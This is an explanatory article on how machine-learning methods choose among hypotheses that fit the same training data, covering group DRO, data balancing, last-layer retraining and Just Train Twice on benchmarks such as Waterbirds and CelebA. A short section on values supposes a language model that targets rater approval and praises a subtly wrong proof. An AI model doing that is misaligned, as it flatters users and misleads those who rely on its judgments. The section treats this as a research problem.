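# Methods for choosing among hypotheses that fit the same training data

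## What does it mean for several hypotheses to fit the same training data?

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a rule from a training set, which is a collection of examples that each come with the right answer, called a label. A hypothesis is any rule from inputs to outputs that the program could have learned from those examples. Developers usually judge the learned rule on further examples from the same source. More than one hypothesis nearly always fits the training set. Some of these hypotheses agree on every training example but give different answers on new kinds of input. Usually the designers wanted only one of them, the intended rule.

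The standard illustration is a photo classifier for cows and camels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a thought experiment in which most of the cow photos are taken in green pastures and most of the camel photos in deserts. The trained network fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach, because it kept its training error low by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses a sharper version, with cows on grass and camels on sand, in which a classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background are both perfect in training. For a photo of a cow in a desert, the first predicts "cow" and the second "camel", so a single label for that photo settles which to keep. A disambiguating example is a labeled input like this one, on which the candidate hypotheses differ,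 and the training set contains none. The background is a spurious feature, a property of the input that predicts the label in training but not in general.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected real cases of this failure under the name shortcut learning: networks that miss a cow on a beach, one that captions an empty green hillside as grazing sheep, and a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from familiar hospitals but surprisingly badly on those from new ones. The detector had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) introduced photos from twenty fixed camera traps for measuring how well recognition carries over to places absent from training.

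### The near-optimal set

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation or ERM, picks the hypothesis with the lowest average loss over the training set:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal F} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the collection of hypotheses the model can express, and $\ell$ is the penalty for answering $f(x_i)$ when the label is $y_i$. The risk $L(f)$ is the loss one would expect on fresh examples from the same source. Lee and colleagues define the near-optimal set as everything whose risk is at most some small number $\varepsilon$:

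$$\mathcal F^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal F : L(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

Training data are underspecified when this set contains hypotheses that disagree on new inputs.

A held-out test can't sort out the hypotheses in the set if its photos come from the same source as the training photos. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, each hypothesis in the set is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the source's photos. Wherever two of them disagree, at least one is wrong, so they disagree on at most a share $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 per cent, a test of 1,000 photos contains on average no more than two on which their answers differ, and at $\varepsilon = 0$ there are none. A larger test from the same pastures and deserts has the same defect. The disagreement rate is the share of unlabelled inputs on which two hypotheses give different answers. On photos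 from elsewhere it can take any value, and for cows in deserts and camels in pastures it is 100 per cent.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how common it is in practice for several hypotheses to fit the same training data. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, checked that the models did equally well on held-out data, and then ran stress tests, which are evaluations built to probe a specific behaviour. The models' stress-test results differed in every application they tried, including medical imaging and prediction from health records. If the only problem had been a conflict between the training data and the task, models trained in the same way should have shared the same defects.

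The conflict case does exist, and D'Amour and colleagues treat it separately. One skin-lesion classifier relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image does not show, so a model that ignores the ink would score worse in training. For small $\varepsilon$, the intended rule is then outside the near-optimal set, so searching the set cannot find it.

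### Complete and incomplete correlation

Most results about spurious features depend on a distinction that Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) draw in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. In a complete correlation, the spurious feature and the intended rule agree on every training example. In an incomplete one, they disagree on a few examples, such as a photo of a cow on sand when the other cows are on grass. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, measure the correlation with the "spurious ratio", the share of inputs where the spurious hypothesis gives the true answer. This ratio is one minus the rate at which the spurious hypothesis and the intended rule disagree, so a complete correlation has a ratio of 1.

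In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, pasture appears in 80 per cent of the cow photos from one country and 90 per cent of those from another, and they treat this difference as the sign that the background is unreliable. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) points out that the first country is enough by itself, because a fifth of its cow photos show no grass, so grass cannot be what makes something a cow. The paper also acknowledges that if some photos are labelled "cow" but contain no cow, this stricter standard counts against the features of cows as well.

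How much data does it take to expose a bad rule? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer with a model of learning as data compression. A learner pays once to describe its rule, $C(f)$ bits, and then pays $D(f)$ surplus bits for each of $N$ labels that the rule predicts imperfectly. It takes the rule with the lowest total, $C(f) + N \cdot D(f)$. Setting the totals for the animal rule and the background rule equal gives the point at which the more complex animal rule becomes the cheaper one:

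$$N > \frac{C(\text{animal}) - C(\text{background})}{D(\text{background}) - D(\text{animal})}$$

Suppose the animal rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the background rule. If the background rule needs half a bit more per label, the switch to the animal rule comes at 20,000 photos. If it needs a hundredth of a bit more, the switch comes at a million. If animal and background are completely correlated, the background rule needs no extra bits per label, so the switch never comes, however many photos are added. On handwritten digits with an added colour cue and watermarks, Marty and colleagues found that neural networks moved between features in the order the model predicts. They also found a range in which more data does harm, because with enough data a network can learn complicated cues that hold only in the training environments.

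### How ordinary training chooses anyway

The ERM formula does not distinguish between hypotheses with equal loss, but training always returns one. Benoit and colleagues describe it as the hypothesis most aligned with the learning algorithm's inductive bias, which is its tendency to select some hypotheses over others that fit equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation procedure. In their toy example, stars and moons appear in fixed corners of an image, and shape, location or the number of white pixels could each separate them. A plain fully connected network learned location. The design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, would have prevented it from using location. In either case the training loss would have looked fine, without showing that other hypotheses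 fit the data equally well.

The best-studied inductive bias is simplicity bias, the tendency to find simple functions. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested it with images that each joined a handwritten digit to a photo. One class paired zeros with cars, and the other paired ones with trucks. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images, then scrambled one half at a time. Scrambling the photos had no effect, but scrambling the digits destroyed the predictions. The photos were not too hard to learn, since one of the four networks reached 95.4 per cent accuracy on the photos alone. Training several networks independently and pooling their answers did not help, because each network relied on the digits.

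*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), a later re-analysis, reports that networks do pick up information from the photo half. It relies on a spectral analysis that treats the top-ranked components as the most important features. This finding need not contradict the scrambling test, which measured only outputs, because a network may carry information about the truck that it does not use in its final answer.

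I think the other experiment in the 2020 paper is more worrying for anyone who hopes that a few exceptions will solve the problem.

 

Shah and colleagues gave small networks one simple feature that predicted the label 95 per cent of the time and several complex ones that predicted it perfectly, so the data favoured the complex features. The networks used the simple one anyway and stopped at about 95 per cent test accuracy. Their training accuracy was above 98 per cent, which suggests that they memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning from them. The same networks reached 100 per cent test accuracy once the simple feature was removed. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work on transformers, the architecture behind language models, in which the bias towards simplicity is strong enough that researchers can construct noisy datasets on which transformers fail to learn.

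### Why something has to be added

When an input outside the training set has two possible answers, every function that fits the training data and gives the first answer has a counterpart that fits equally well and gives the second. Fit alone therefore gives no reason to prefer either answer. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with functions of seven binary digits, which have 128 possible inputs. If 64 of those inputs are used for training, $2^{64}$ functions (about 20 billion billion) fit perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the other 64. Neural networks do much better when the target is simple, but their performance on simple targets got worse when the researchers weakened their bias towards simple functions. A network needs this bias to learn anything at all, so simply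 removing it would not solve the problem, even though it also produces the background classifier.

What remains is to add information from outside the labelled training set, or to change the bias. The main options are these:

- **Group labels.** Someone marks which cows stand on grass and which on sand, and training gives weight to the rare combinations. Under complete correlation the rare combinations are empty.
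- **Environments.** The photos come sorted by country or camera, and training looks for a rule that holds in all of them. If every country keeps its cows on grass, the background rule passes too.
- **Unlabelled new inputs.** A pile of photos from the place of use, desert cows included, shows where the candidates disagree, though not which of them is right.
- **A few new labels.** These can settle the matter even under complete correlation, provided that the intended rule is among the candidates.
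- **A different inductive bias.** A change of architecture or pretraining can make the intended rule the easy one to learn.

The last option usually still requires new information. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) returned to joined digits and photos and changed only the activation function, the small non-linear step inside each unit of the network. With the usual function, the network relied on the digit and did no better than chance on the photo. With one tuned for the photo, it shifted towards the photo, although with long enough training it drifted back to the digit. The preference for digits is therefore not inevitable, but Teney and colleagues tuned the function on validation images in which only the photo predicted the label, so they had already used disambiguating examples to choose the photo. Lee and colleagues suggest that a person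 could inspect which part of the image each classifier uses. This takes no new labels, but it also depends on new information, because the person must already know that the animal matters and the grass does not.

### The same problem with values

Daniels and colleagues argue that underspecification matters particularly for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Language models are a clear example. Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers post-train the model on demonstrations of good answers, on preference data (people compare two answers and mark the better one), or with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. The scores often come from a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences.

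Now consider what such a model ends up aiming at, its value target. Three candidates fit a great deal of the same data:

- **Goodness:** answers that really are good by the standard the designers had in mind, whether or not anyone can tell.
- **Rater approval:** answers that the people or models doing the grading would score highly.
- **Assistant stereotype:** answers that a stereotypical AI assistant would give, the polite and cautious character familiar from written portrayals of such systems.

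These definitions don't make the second or third a malfunction, and a model with any of the three could be pleasant to use. All three lead to the same courteous, correct reply when a user asks how to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius. They can lead to different replies when a user submits a proof with a subtle mistake that most raters would miss. Goodness calls for pointing out the mistake, while approval may favour praise, and the stereotype perhaps a friendly summary with a suggestion to consult an expert.

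The labels in the cows and camels example were correct, but preference labels come from raters, who can be wrong. Rater approval therefore fits the labels almost by definition, while goodness doesn't fit them wherever the raters were wrong. If their mistakes are rare enough, both targets lie in the near-optimal set and the data are underspecified. If mistakes are common, the case is closer to the surgical ink example, because the intended rule fits worse than its rival. In both cases, more labels from the same raters under the same conditions would not favour goodness over approval.

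## What does training on the worst-off group achieve?

Suppose someone has marked whether the animal in each training photo stands on grass or sand. The photos then fall into four groups: cows on grass, camels on sand, cows on sand and camels on grass. The last two groups are small, and a classifier that relies on the background gets every photo in them wrong. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains a model to minimise its loss on whichever group has the highest loss. It needs to know the groups only during training.

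### The objective

Where ordinary training minimises the average loss, group DRO minimises the largest of the group averages:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g\in\mathcal G}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal G$ for the set of groups and $\hat P_g$ for the training examples in group $g$. The name comes from a second reading of the formula. Suppose the same groups appear after training, but in unknown proportions. The model's expected loss is then an average of the group losses weighted by those proportions, so it can't exceed the largest group loss. It equals that loss when all the examples come from the worst group. A model that does well on its worst group therefore does well under any proportions. This argument covers changes in the groups' proportions, but not changes in what a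 group contains.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photos, of which 950 follow the background correlation and 50 break it (25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass), and each error counts as a loss of 1. The background rule is wrong only on the 50 exceptions, so its error rate is 5 per cent on average and 100 per cent on its worst group. Suppose also that the intended rule errs on 8 per cent of every group, perhaps because some animals are small or blurred. Ordinary training selects the background rule because its average error is lower (5 per cent against 8), while group DRO selects the intended rule because its worst-group error is lower (8 per cent against 100).

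Without the 50 exceptions, two of the four groups are empty, and group DRO takes the maximum over the other two. The background rule makes no errors in either, while the intended rule still errs on 8 per cent, so group DRO picks the background rule too. If the intended rule were perfect, the two rules would tie. The objective gives no reason to prefer the intended rule in either case, so group DRO is useful only when the correlation is incomplete.

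### The algorithm

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced an algorithm that makes this objective practical for large networks. It keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights summing to one, and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a group at random, each with the same probability, and draw one training example from it.
2. Raise the weight of that group exponentially with the loss on the example, $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q\,\ell)$, then rescale all the weights so that they sum to one again.
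3. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

The constants $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ set how fast the weights and the parameters move. If the four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each and $\eta_q$ is 0.1, a cow on sand with a loss of 2 multiplies its group's weight by about 1.22, and rescaling brings that weight to 0.29. A cow on grass with a loss of 0.01 hardly changes its group's weight. Weight builds up on the groups that the model keeps getting wrong, and the other groups lose weight through the rescaling. Drawing from each group equally often also matters, because with 25 cows on sand and 475 on grass, each cow on sand comes up 19 times as often as each cow on grass.

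Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at every round, was unstable in some settings. The running time of their own algorithm differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5 per cent. For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, they proved that the gap between the algorithm's worst-group loss and the lowest achievable one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the proof does not cover them and the evidence for using the algorithm on them is experimental.

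### Birds, faces and sentences

Group DRO already existed for shifts in labels and in data sources. Sagawa and colleagues tried it on networks big enough to memorise their training data, using three benchmarks that later papers have kept:

- **Waterbirds.** They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95 per cent of the training images. Of the 4,795 images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land.
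- **CelebA.** The task is to tell blond from dark hair in 162,770 photos of celebrities, and gender is the spurious feature. There are 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men.
- **MultiNLI.** Each of 206,175 examples is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" turn up mostly in contradictions. The smallest of the six groups holds the 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first although it contains a negation.

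The first attempt largely failed. Networks trained to convergence with the usual settings got at least 99 per cent of the training examples right even in the worst group, whichever objective they were trained on, but they did poorly on new examples from that group. In the photo example, this corresponds to a third rule, which is to go by the background but remember each of the 50 exceptions. This rule makes no training errors in any group, so it scores better than the intended rule under both objectives, but it misclassifies every new cow on sand.

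Sagawa and colleagues therefore used regularisation to make memorising harder. One method was a much stronger penalty on large network weights, up to 10,000 times the standard setting. The other was to stop training early, after one pass through the data for the images and three for the sentences. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group in per cent, with ordinary training before the arrow and group DRO after it.

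| Regime | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, to convergence | 60.0 → 76.9 | 41.1 → 41.1 | 65.7 → 66.4 |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3 → 84.6 | 37.8 → 86.7 | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7 → 86.0 | 25.0 → 88.3 | 66.0 → 77.7 |

On the two image sets, regularisation alone made ordinary training worse for the rare groups. A network that can't memorise has to get some training examples wrong, and errors in a rare group add little to the average loss. Under group DRO, those errors add the most to the loss. Regularisation therefore excludes the memorising rule, and the objective determines which of the other two the network learns.

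Some of the gaps in the table overstate the benefit of group DRO, because nobody would choose to stop ordinary training when its worst-group accuracy is 6.7 per cent. When Sagawa and colleagues gave each method its own best settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7 to 91.4 per cent on Waterbirds, from 47.8 to 88.9 on CelebA and from 66.4 to 77.7 on MultiNLI. These gains of roughly 10 to 40 points came with a drop of 1.4 to 3.5 points in average accuracy.

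Part of the Waterbirds result depends on a correction for group size. With the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. A low training loss is therefore a less reliable sign of a low test loss in a small group, so Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples. At $C=2$, the value that did best on their validation images, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent.

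Training on the worst-off group can help even if the groups are not exactly right. In one CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues defined the groups using "wearing lipstick" instead of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent when they trained with the correct groups and 37.8 per cent with ordinary training.

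### Balancing the data instead

In the photo example, simpler methods than group DRO are enough. If the exceptions carry a share $w$ of the total weight, the background rule has a weighted error of $w$ and the intended rule has a weighted error of 8 per cent, so the intended rule does better whenever $w$ is above 8 per cent. Weighting the four groups equally raises $w$ to 50 per cent. An even cruder method is to discard photos until each group has 25 left, then train on the remaining 100 as usual.

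*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared such methods with group DRO on the three benchmarks and on CivilComments, a set of toxic and non-toxic online comments in which mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are the spurious feature. Cutting every group down to the size of the smallest gave an average worst-group accuracy of 78.8 per cent, against 80.5 for group DRO, and made training about seven times faster. This left 224 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 in CelebA, the latter about 3 per cent of the original. Because training on so little data was nearly as accurate as group DRO, Idrissi and colleagues asked whether the benchmarks are too easy.

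Discarding data also made regularisation much less important. With only weak regularisation, group DRO lost 10.3 points on average, while the subsampled models lost 1.5. Reweighting keeps all the majority examples, and a network that can fit all the training data eventually fits them whatever their weights. Subsampling removes most of them, so the background no longer predicts the label in the remaining data.

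The exception was MultiNLI, where group DRO reached 78.0 per cent and the best balancing method 69.6. In the 2019 experiments, giving extra weight to the small groups had done slightly worse on MultiNLI than ordinary training. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that this is because the correlation is mild. Only about 7 per cent of the sentence pairs contain a negation, so a network still has to learn a good deal about the sentences, and it needs the data to do so. Balancing by subsampling discards more than 95 per cent of the pairs to remove a cue that helps on a small part of them. Group DRO can arrive at weights between those of ordinary training and those of full balancing.

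For convex losses, fixed weights could in principle replace the adaptive algorithm. Sagawa and colleagues proved that some fixed weighting always reproduces the group DRO solution in this case, but finding it requires solving the group DRO problem first. For non-convex losses, such a weighting may not exist. In their counterexample with two data points, every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0, while group DRO achieves 0.6.

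Balancing the classes can also lower accuracy on the worst group. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that this accuracy can collapse during fine-tuning with standard settings when the small class is sampled more often or given a larger weight in the loss. Removing data to balance the classes also lowered it on some datasets.

The most important practical result in Idrissi and colleagues' paper is that group labels helped more in choosing a model than in training one. Developers use a validation set of held-out data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When the researchers chose models by average accuracy on this set instead of worst-group accuracy, every method's worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points. When they searched 50 settings and chose by the worst group, even ordinary training reached 85.5 per cent on Waterbirds, less than two points behind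 group DRO.

### Retraining only the last layer

If a network carries information about the animal but still classifies by the background, the fault may lie mostly in the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this idea by training networks on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and then evaluating them on images of the birds against a plain grey background. A network trained with the usual 95 per cent correlation between bird type and background scored 73.8 per cent on the worst group of normal test images and 93.7 per cent on the grey ones. With a 100 per cent correlation, the figures were 38.4 and 94 per cent. The second network's training images included no waterbirds on land, yet it could recognise waterbirds about as well as a network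 trained on balanced data.

These networks had been pretrained on a large collection of ordinary photos, which must have helped. But Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar without pretraining, on images that join a simple digit to a harder picture. When the digit and the picture were completely correlated in training, the networks got 0 per cent on the worst group, as expected from the scrambling test of Shah and colleagues. A simple classifier trained on the networks' internal features could still identify the harder picture with high accuracy if it was another digit or a piece of clothing. For cars and trucks, the hardest pictures, this worked well only when the correlation was incomplete.

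Their method, deep feature reweighting, therefore trains a network in the ordinary way, discards its last layer, and fits a new one on a small held-out set in which all groups are the same size. Only this small set needs group labels, and the main setting to tune is the strength of one penalty. The table compares the method's worst-group accuracy, in per cent, with the earlier results.

| Method | Tested by | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
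|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 | – |
| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | – |
| Ordinary training | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Groups cut to equal size | Idrissi and colleagues | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | Idrissi and colleagues | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |
| Ordinary training | Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
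| Last layer retrained | Kirichenko and colleagues | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

On Waterbirds, the three figures for ordinary training span almost 22 points, while the four for the corrective methods are within 6 points of each other. Careful tuning of the baseline matters more there than the choice of correction. Group DRO again keeps a lead only on MultiNLI, though retraining the last layer closes most of the gap.

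Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and did harm when the balance was worse. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training set and the held-out set, keeping the amount of data fixed. Some earlier results had suggested that retraining helps even when the two sets are equally unbalanced. The team first suspected a geometric effect, in which the features of each class collapse to a single point during training but stay spread out on held-out data, but their measurements did not support this.

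Last-layer retraining is another form of data balancing, applied to features that ordinary training has already produced. It can help even after training on a complete correlation because the balanced held-out set contains the exceptions that the training set lacked. It can't help if the relevant features are missing or too entangled with the spurious ones. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

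### When group DRO still earns its cost

In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) left out the case in which only the proportions of the groups change, because existing methods perform alike there and further tuning gains nothing. They tested a harder case in which the small group itself also changes. In their version of CelebA, blond men never wear glasses in the training and validation photos but always do in the test photos. Worst-group accuracy fell to 59.2 per cent with group DRO and 65.5 per cent with last-layer retraining.

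*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) proposed a remedy for such cases. During training, the method shifts each example's internal features slightly in the most damaging direction, so that the model also has to handle variants of each group. It reached 72.4 per cent in tests by Shen and colleagues. Their own method, which learns the size of the shifts from validation data instead of searching over a grid, reached 82.8 per cent. A version of it without shifts reached 77.0 per cent, so nearly half of the improvement came from something other than the shifts. Their method also trains the network's features on the group-labelled validation set, which standard group DRO uses only for choosing settings.

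Very small datasets suit group DRO better. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built training sets of 800 images with 8 in each minority group, and also used a real medical dataset. Applied to networks that already relied on the spurious feature, group DRO achieved higher worst-group accuracy than last-layer retraining in seven of nine comparisons. On tissue scans with a colour cast as the spurious feature, it raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2 to 53.9 per cent, while last-layer retraining reached 23.0. On faces with a watermark, it did worse than no correction in one version (4.8 against 7.3) and far better in the other (42.7 against 1.0).

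These numbers are hard to generalise from for two reasons. First, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on 32 images that the network had already seen. The method works best with new images, and they acknowledge that reusing old ones probably weakened its results. Second, their validation sets held only two images from each minority group, so measured accuracy on such a group could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, and choosing settings on that basis is close to guessing. Sagawa and colleagues, by contrast, made the Waterbirds images themselves, so they could split the validation images of each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds. They warned that tuning would be noisier without an even split.

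The best method overall in Delzer and Bender's comparison generates altered versions of the training images that flip the network's answer, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. The teacher should be a human expert, but the experiments used a model trained on balanced data. Delzer and Bender point out that this method can run when a group has no training examples, whereas group DRO and last-layer retraining cannot. Its advantage comes from new labels, because each altered image on which the teacher corrects the network's answer is a disambiguating example.

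Small groups can also make the group weights unstable. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) applies group DRO to lung scans, with groups as small as the five training scans from women with squamous cell carcinoma. If the weights change quickly in response to so little data, nearly all the weight can end up on one hard group. To prevent this, the method adds a penalty that pulls the weights back towards equality, which makes it a compromise between group DRO and plain balancing.

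In other medical uses, the problem is unpredictable group proportions rather than a spurious feature. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by which tests their doctors ordered. How common each combination of tests is depends on clinical habit, which changes over time, so we want to know how a model performs under the worst mixture of groups, and this is the situation the objective describes most literally.

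The algorithm needs more examples as the number of groups grows. In Sagawa and colleagues' convergence bound, the number of groups $m$ is outside the square root, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ can take on the order of $m^2 \log m/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Sampling all groups equally often is wasteful when only a few of them are hard. Algorithms that decide adaptively which groups to sample have reduced the bound to $m \log m/\varepsilon^2$, which is about 64 times smaller for 64 groups, ignoring constants.

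*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to cases where the number of available examples varies from round to round, for example because human reviewers have limited time. If $r$ examples are available in a round, the algorithm takes one from a group drawn according to the current weights, so that hard groups come up more often. It takes the other $r-1$ from different groups chosen at random, in case a group it has rarely sampled has become hard. To correct for sampling some groups more often than others, it divides each observed loss by the probability of having sampled that group. If only one example is available, the algorithm can't make these random checks, so it adds a small constant to that probability to prevent a rarely sampled group from causing large swings in the estimates.

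With a fixed $r$, the error after $t$ rounds is at most of the order of $\sqrt{m \log m/(rt)}$. This bound depends on the total number of examples, $rt$, and halving it takes four times as many. Like the earlier guarantee, this one assumes convex losses. It also assumes that the learner can request a new example from any group it chooses, which a fixed training set doesn't allow. Where that is possible, even a complete correlation in the original data is not an obstacle, because the learner can request examples of cows on sand.

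## What if nobody knows which examples break the correlation?

Marking the background of every training photo takes a lot of work, and someone must first suspect that the background matters. An easier approach is to use the mistakes of an ordinary model. If the model classifies by background, it gets cows on sand wrong, so its errors are a rough list of the photos that break the correlation. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting in situations that a designer can often generate. A second program can therefore search for situations in which the agent does badly.

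### Using a first model's mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method with two stages:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, stop early, and collect the set $E$ of training examples that it misclassifies.
2. Train a new model in the ordinary way, but count each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times.

The second stage minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad w_i = \lambda \text{ for mistakes in } E,\quad w_i = 1 \text{ for the rest}$$

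If the first model misses exactly the 50 exceptions in the earlier set of 1,000 photos, counting each of them twice raises their share of the total weight from 5 to 9.5 per cent. That is enough for the intended rule, with its 8 per cent error rate, to beat the background rule. Stopping the first model's training early keeps it from memorising the exceptions, which would leave $E$ empty.

Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6 to 86.7 per cent on Waterbirds, from 47.2 to 81.1 on CelebA, from 67.9 to 72.6 on MultiNLI and from 57.4 to 69.3 on CivilComments. On average, it closed three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO without using group labels for the training set.

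On Waterbirds, the list of mistakes included 87.5 per cent of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1 per cent of the list. Some of the other entries were useful too. Removing waterbirds on water from the list cut worst-group accuracy to 80.7 per cent, even though they follow the correlation, probably because waterbirds of any kind are scarce in the training set. Swapping each listed photo for a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by less than a point, so the mix of groups matters and the particular photos do not.

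### Splitting the data into environments

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, also start from an ordinary model, called the reference model. They then divide the training data into two artificial environments so that the same output from the reference model goes with different labels in each. If the reference model uses only the background, the most extreme split puts every photo that follows the correlation in one environment and every exception in the other. Grass then appears with cows in the first environment and with camels in the second. Finally, they train a new model on the two environments, using either group DRO or a method for finding a rule that holds in both.

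On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3 to 78.7 per cent. Group DRO, which was given the true groups, reached 84.6 per cent. Creager and colleagues also used Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label well in training and badly in the test. A quarter of the labels are flipped, so a classifier that relies on shape can reach at most 75 per cent. Ordinary training scored 13.8 per cent and environment inference scored 68.4 per cent. An invariance method that had the real environments scored 65.5 per cent.

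Both methods need training examples that break the correlation. If the background always matches the label, a model that relies on the background makes no errors that would reveal this, and there are no examples to put in the second environment. Both methods also assume that the first model learns the wrong feature. When Creager and colleagues reduced the label noise in Coloured MNIST below 10 per cent, shape became a better predictor than colour, and ordinary training learned shape. Environment inference then treated shape as the feature to remove, and failed.

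Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that this assumption can't be checked from the pooled data alone. In their example, shape agrees with the label 75 per cent of the time and colour 85 per cent. Two different histories could have produced these data:

- Shape agrees 75 per cent of the time in both of two environments, while colour agrees 80 per cent of the time in one and 90 in the other. Shape is the stable feature.
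- Colour agrees 85 per cent of the time in both, while shape agrees 80 per cent of the time in one and 70 in the other. Colour is the stable feature.

After pooling, every combination of shape, colour and label is equally common under either history, so no amount of pooled data can distinguish the two histories. Lin and colleagues built a dataset of the second kind, with colour as the intended feature. Environment inference scored 17.8 per cent on it, while ordinary training scored 80.1 per cent. They propose using extra information about each example, such as when or where it was collected, from which a program can infer useful environments.

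### Group labels for tuning

Methods that train without group labels usually still need some to choose their settings. When Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 62.5 per cent on Waterbirds and from 81.1 to 40.6 per cent on CelebA. The labelled set can be small: on Waterbirds, 119 validation images kept worst-group accuracy at 86.9 per cent, though it fell to 76.0 per cent with half as many. But labelling even a few images requires knowing what the spurious feature is.

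*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still selects the final model with the best worst-group accuracy for every method it compares, including methods designed to work without group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) reports a method that finds groups by itself and roughly matches methods with labelled validation data on Waterbirds, CelebA and Coloured MNIST, though it does worse on another benchmark. Lin and colleagues' theorem implies that such a method's success depends on assumptions that suit these datasets.

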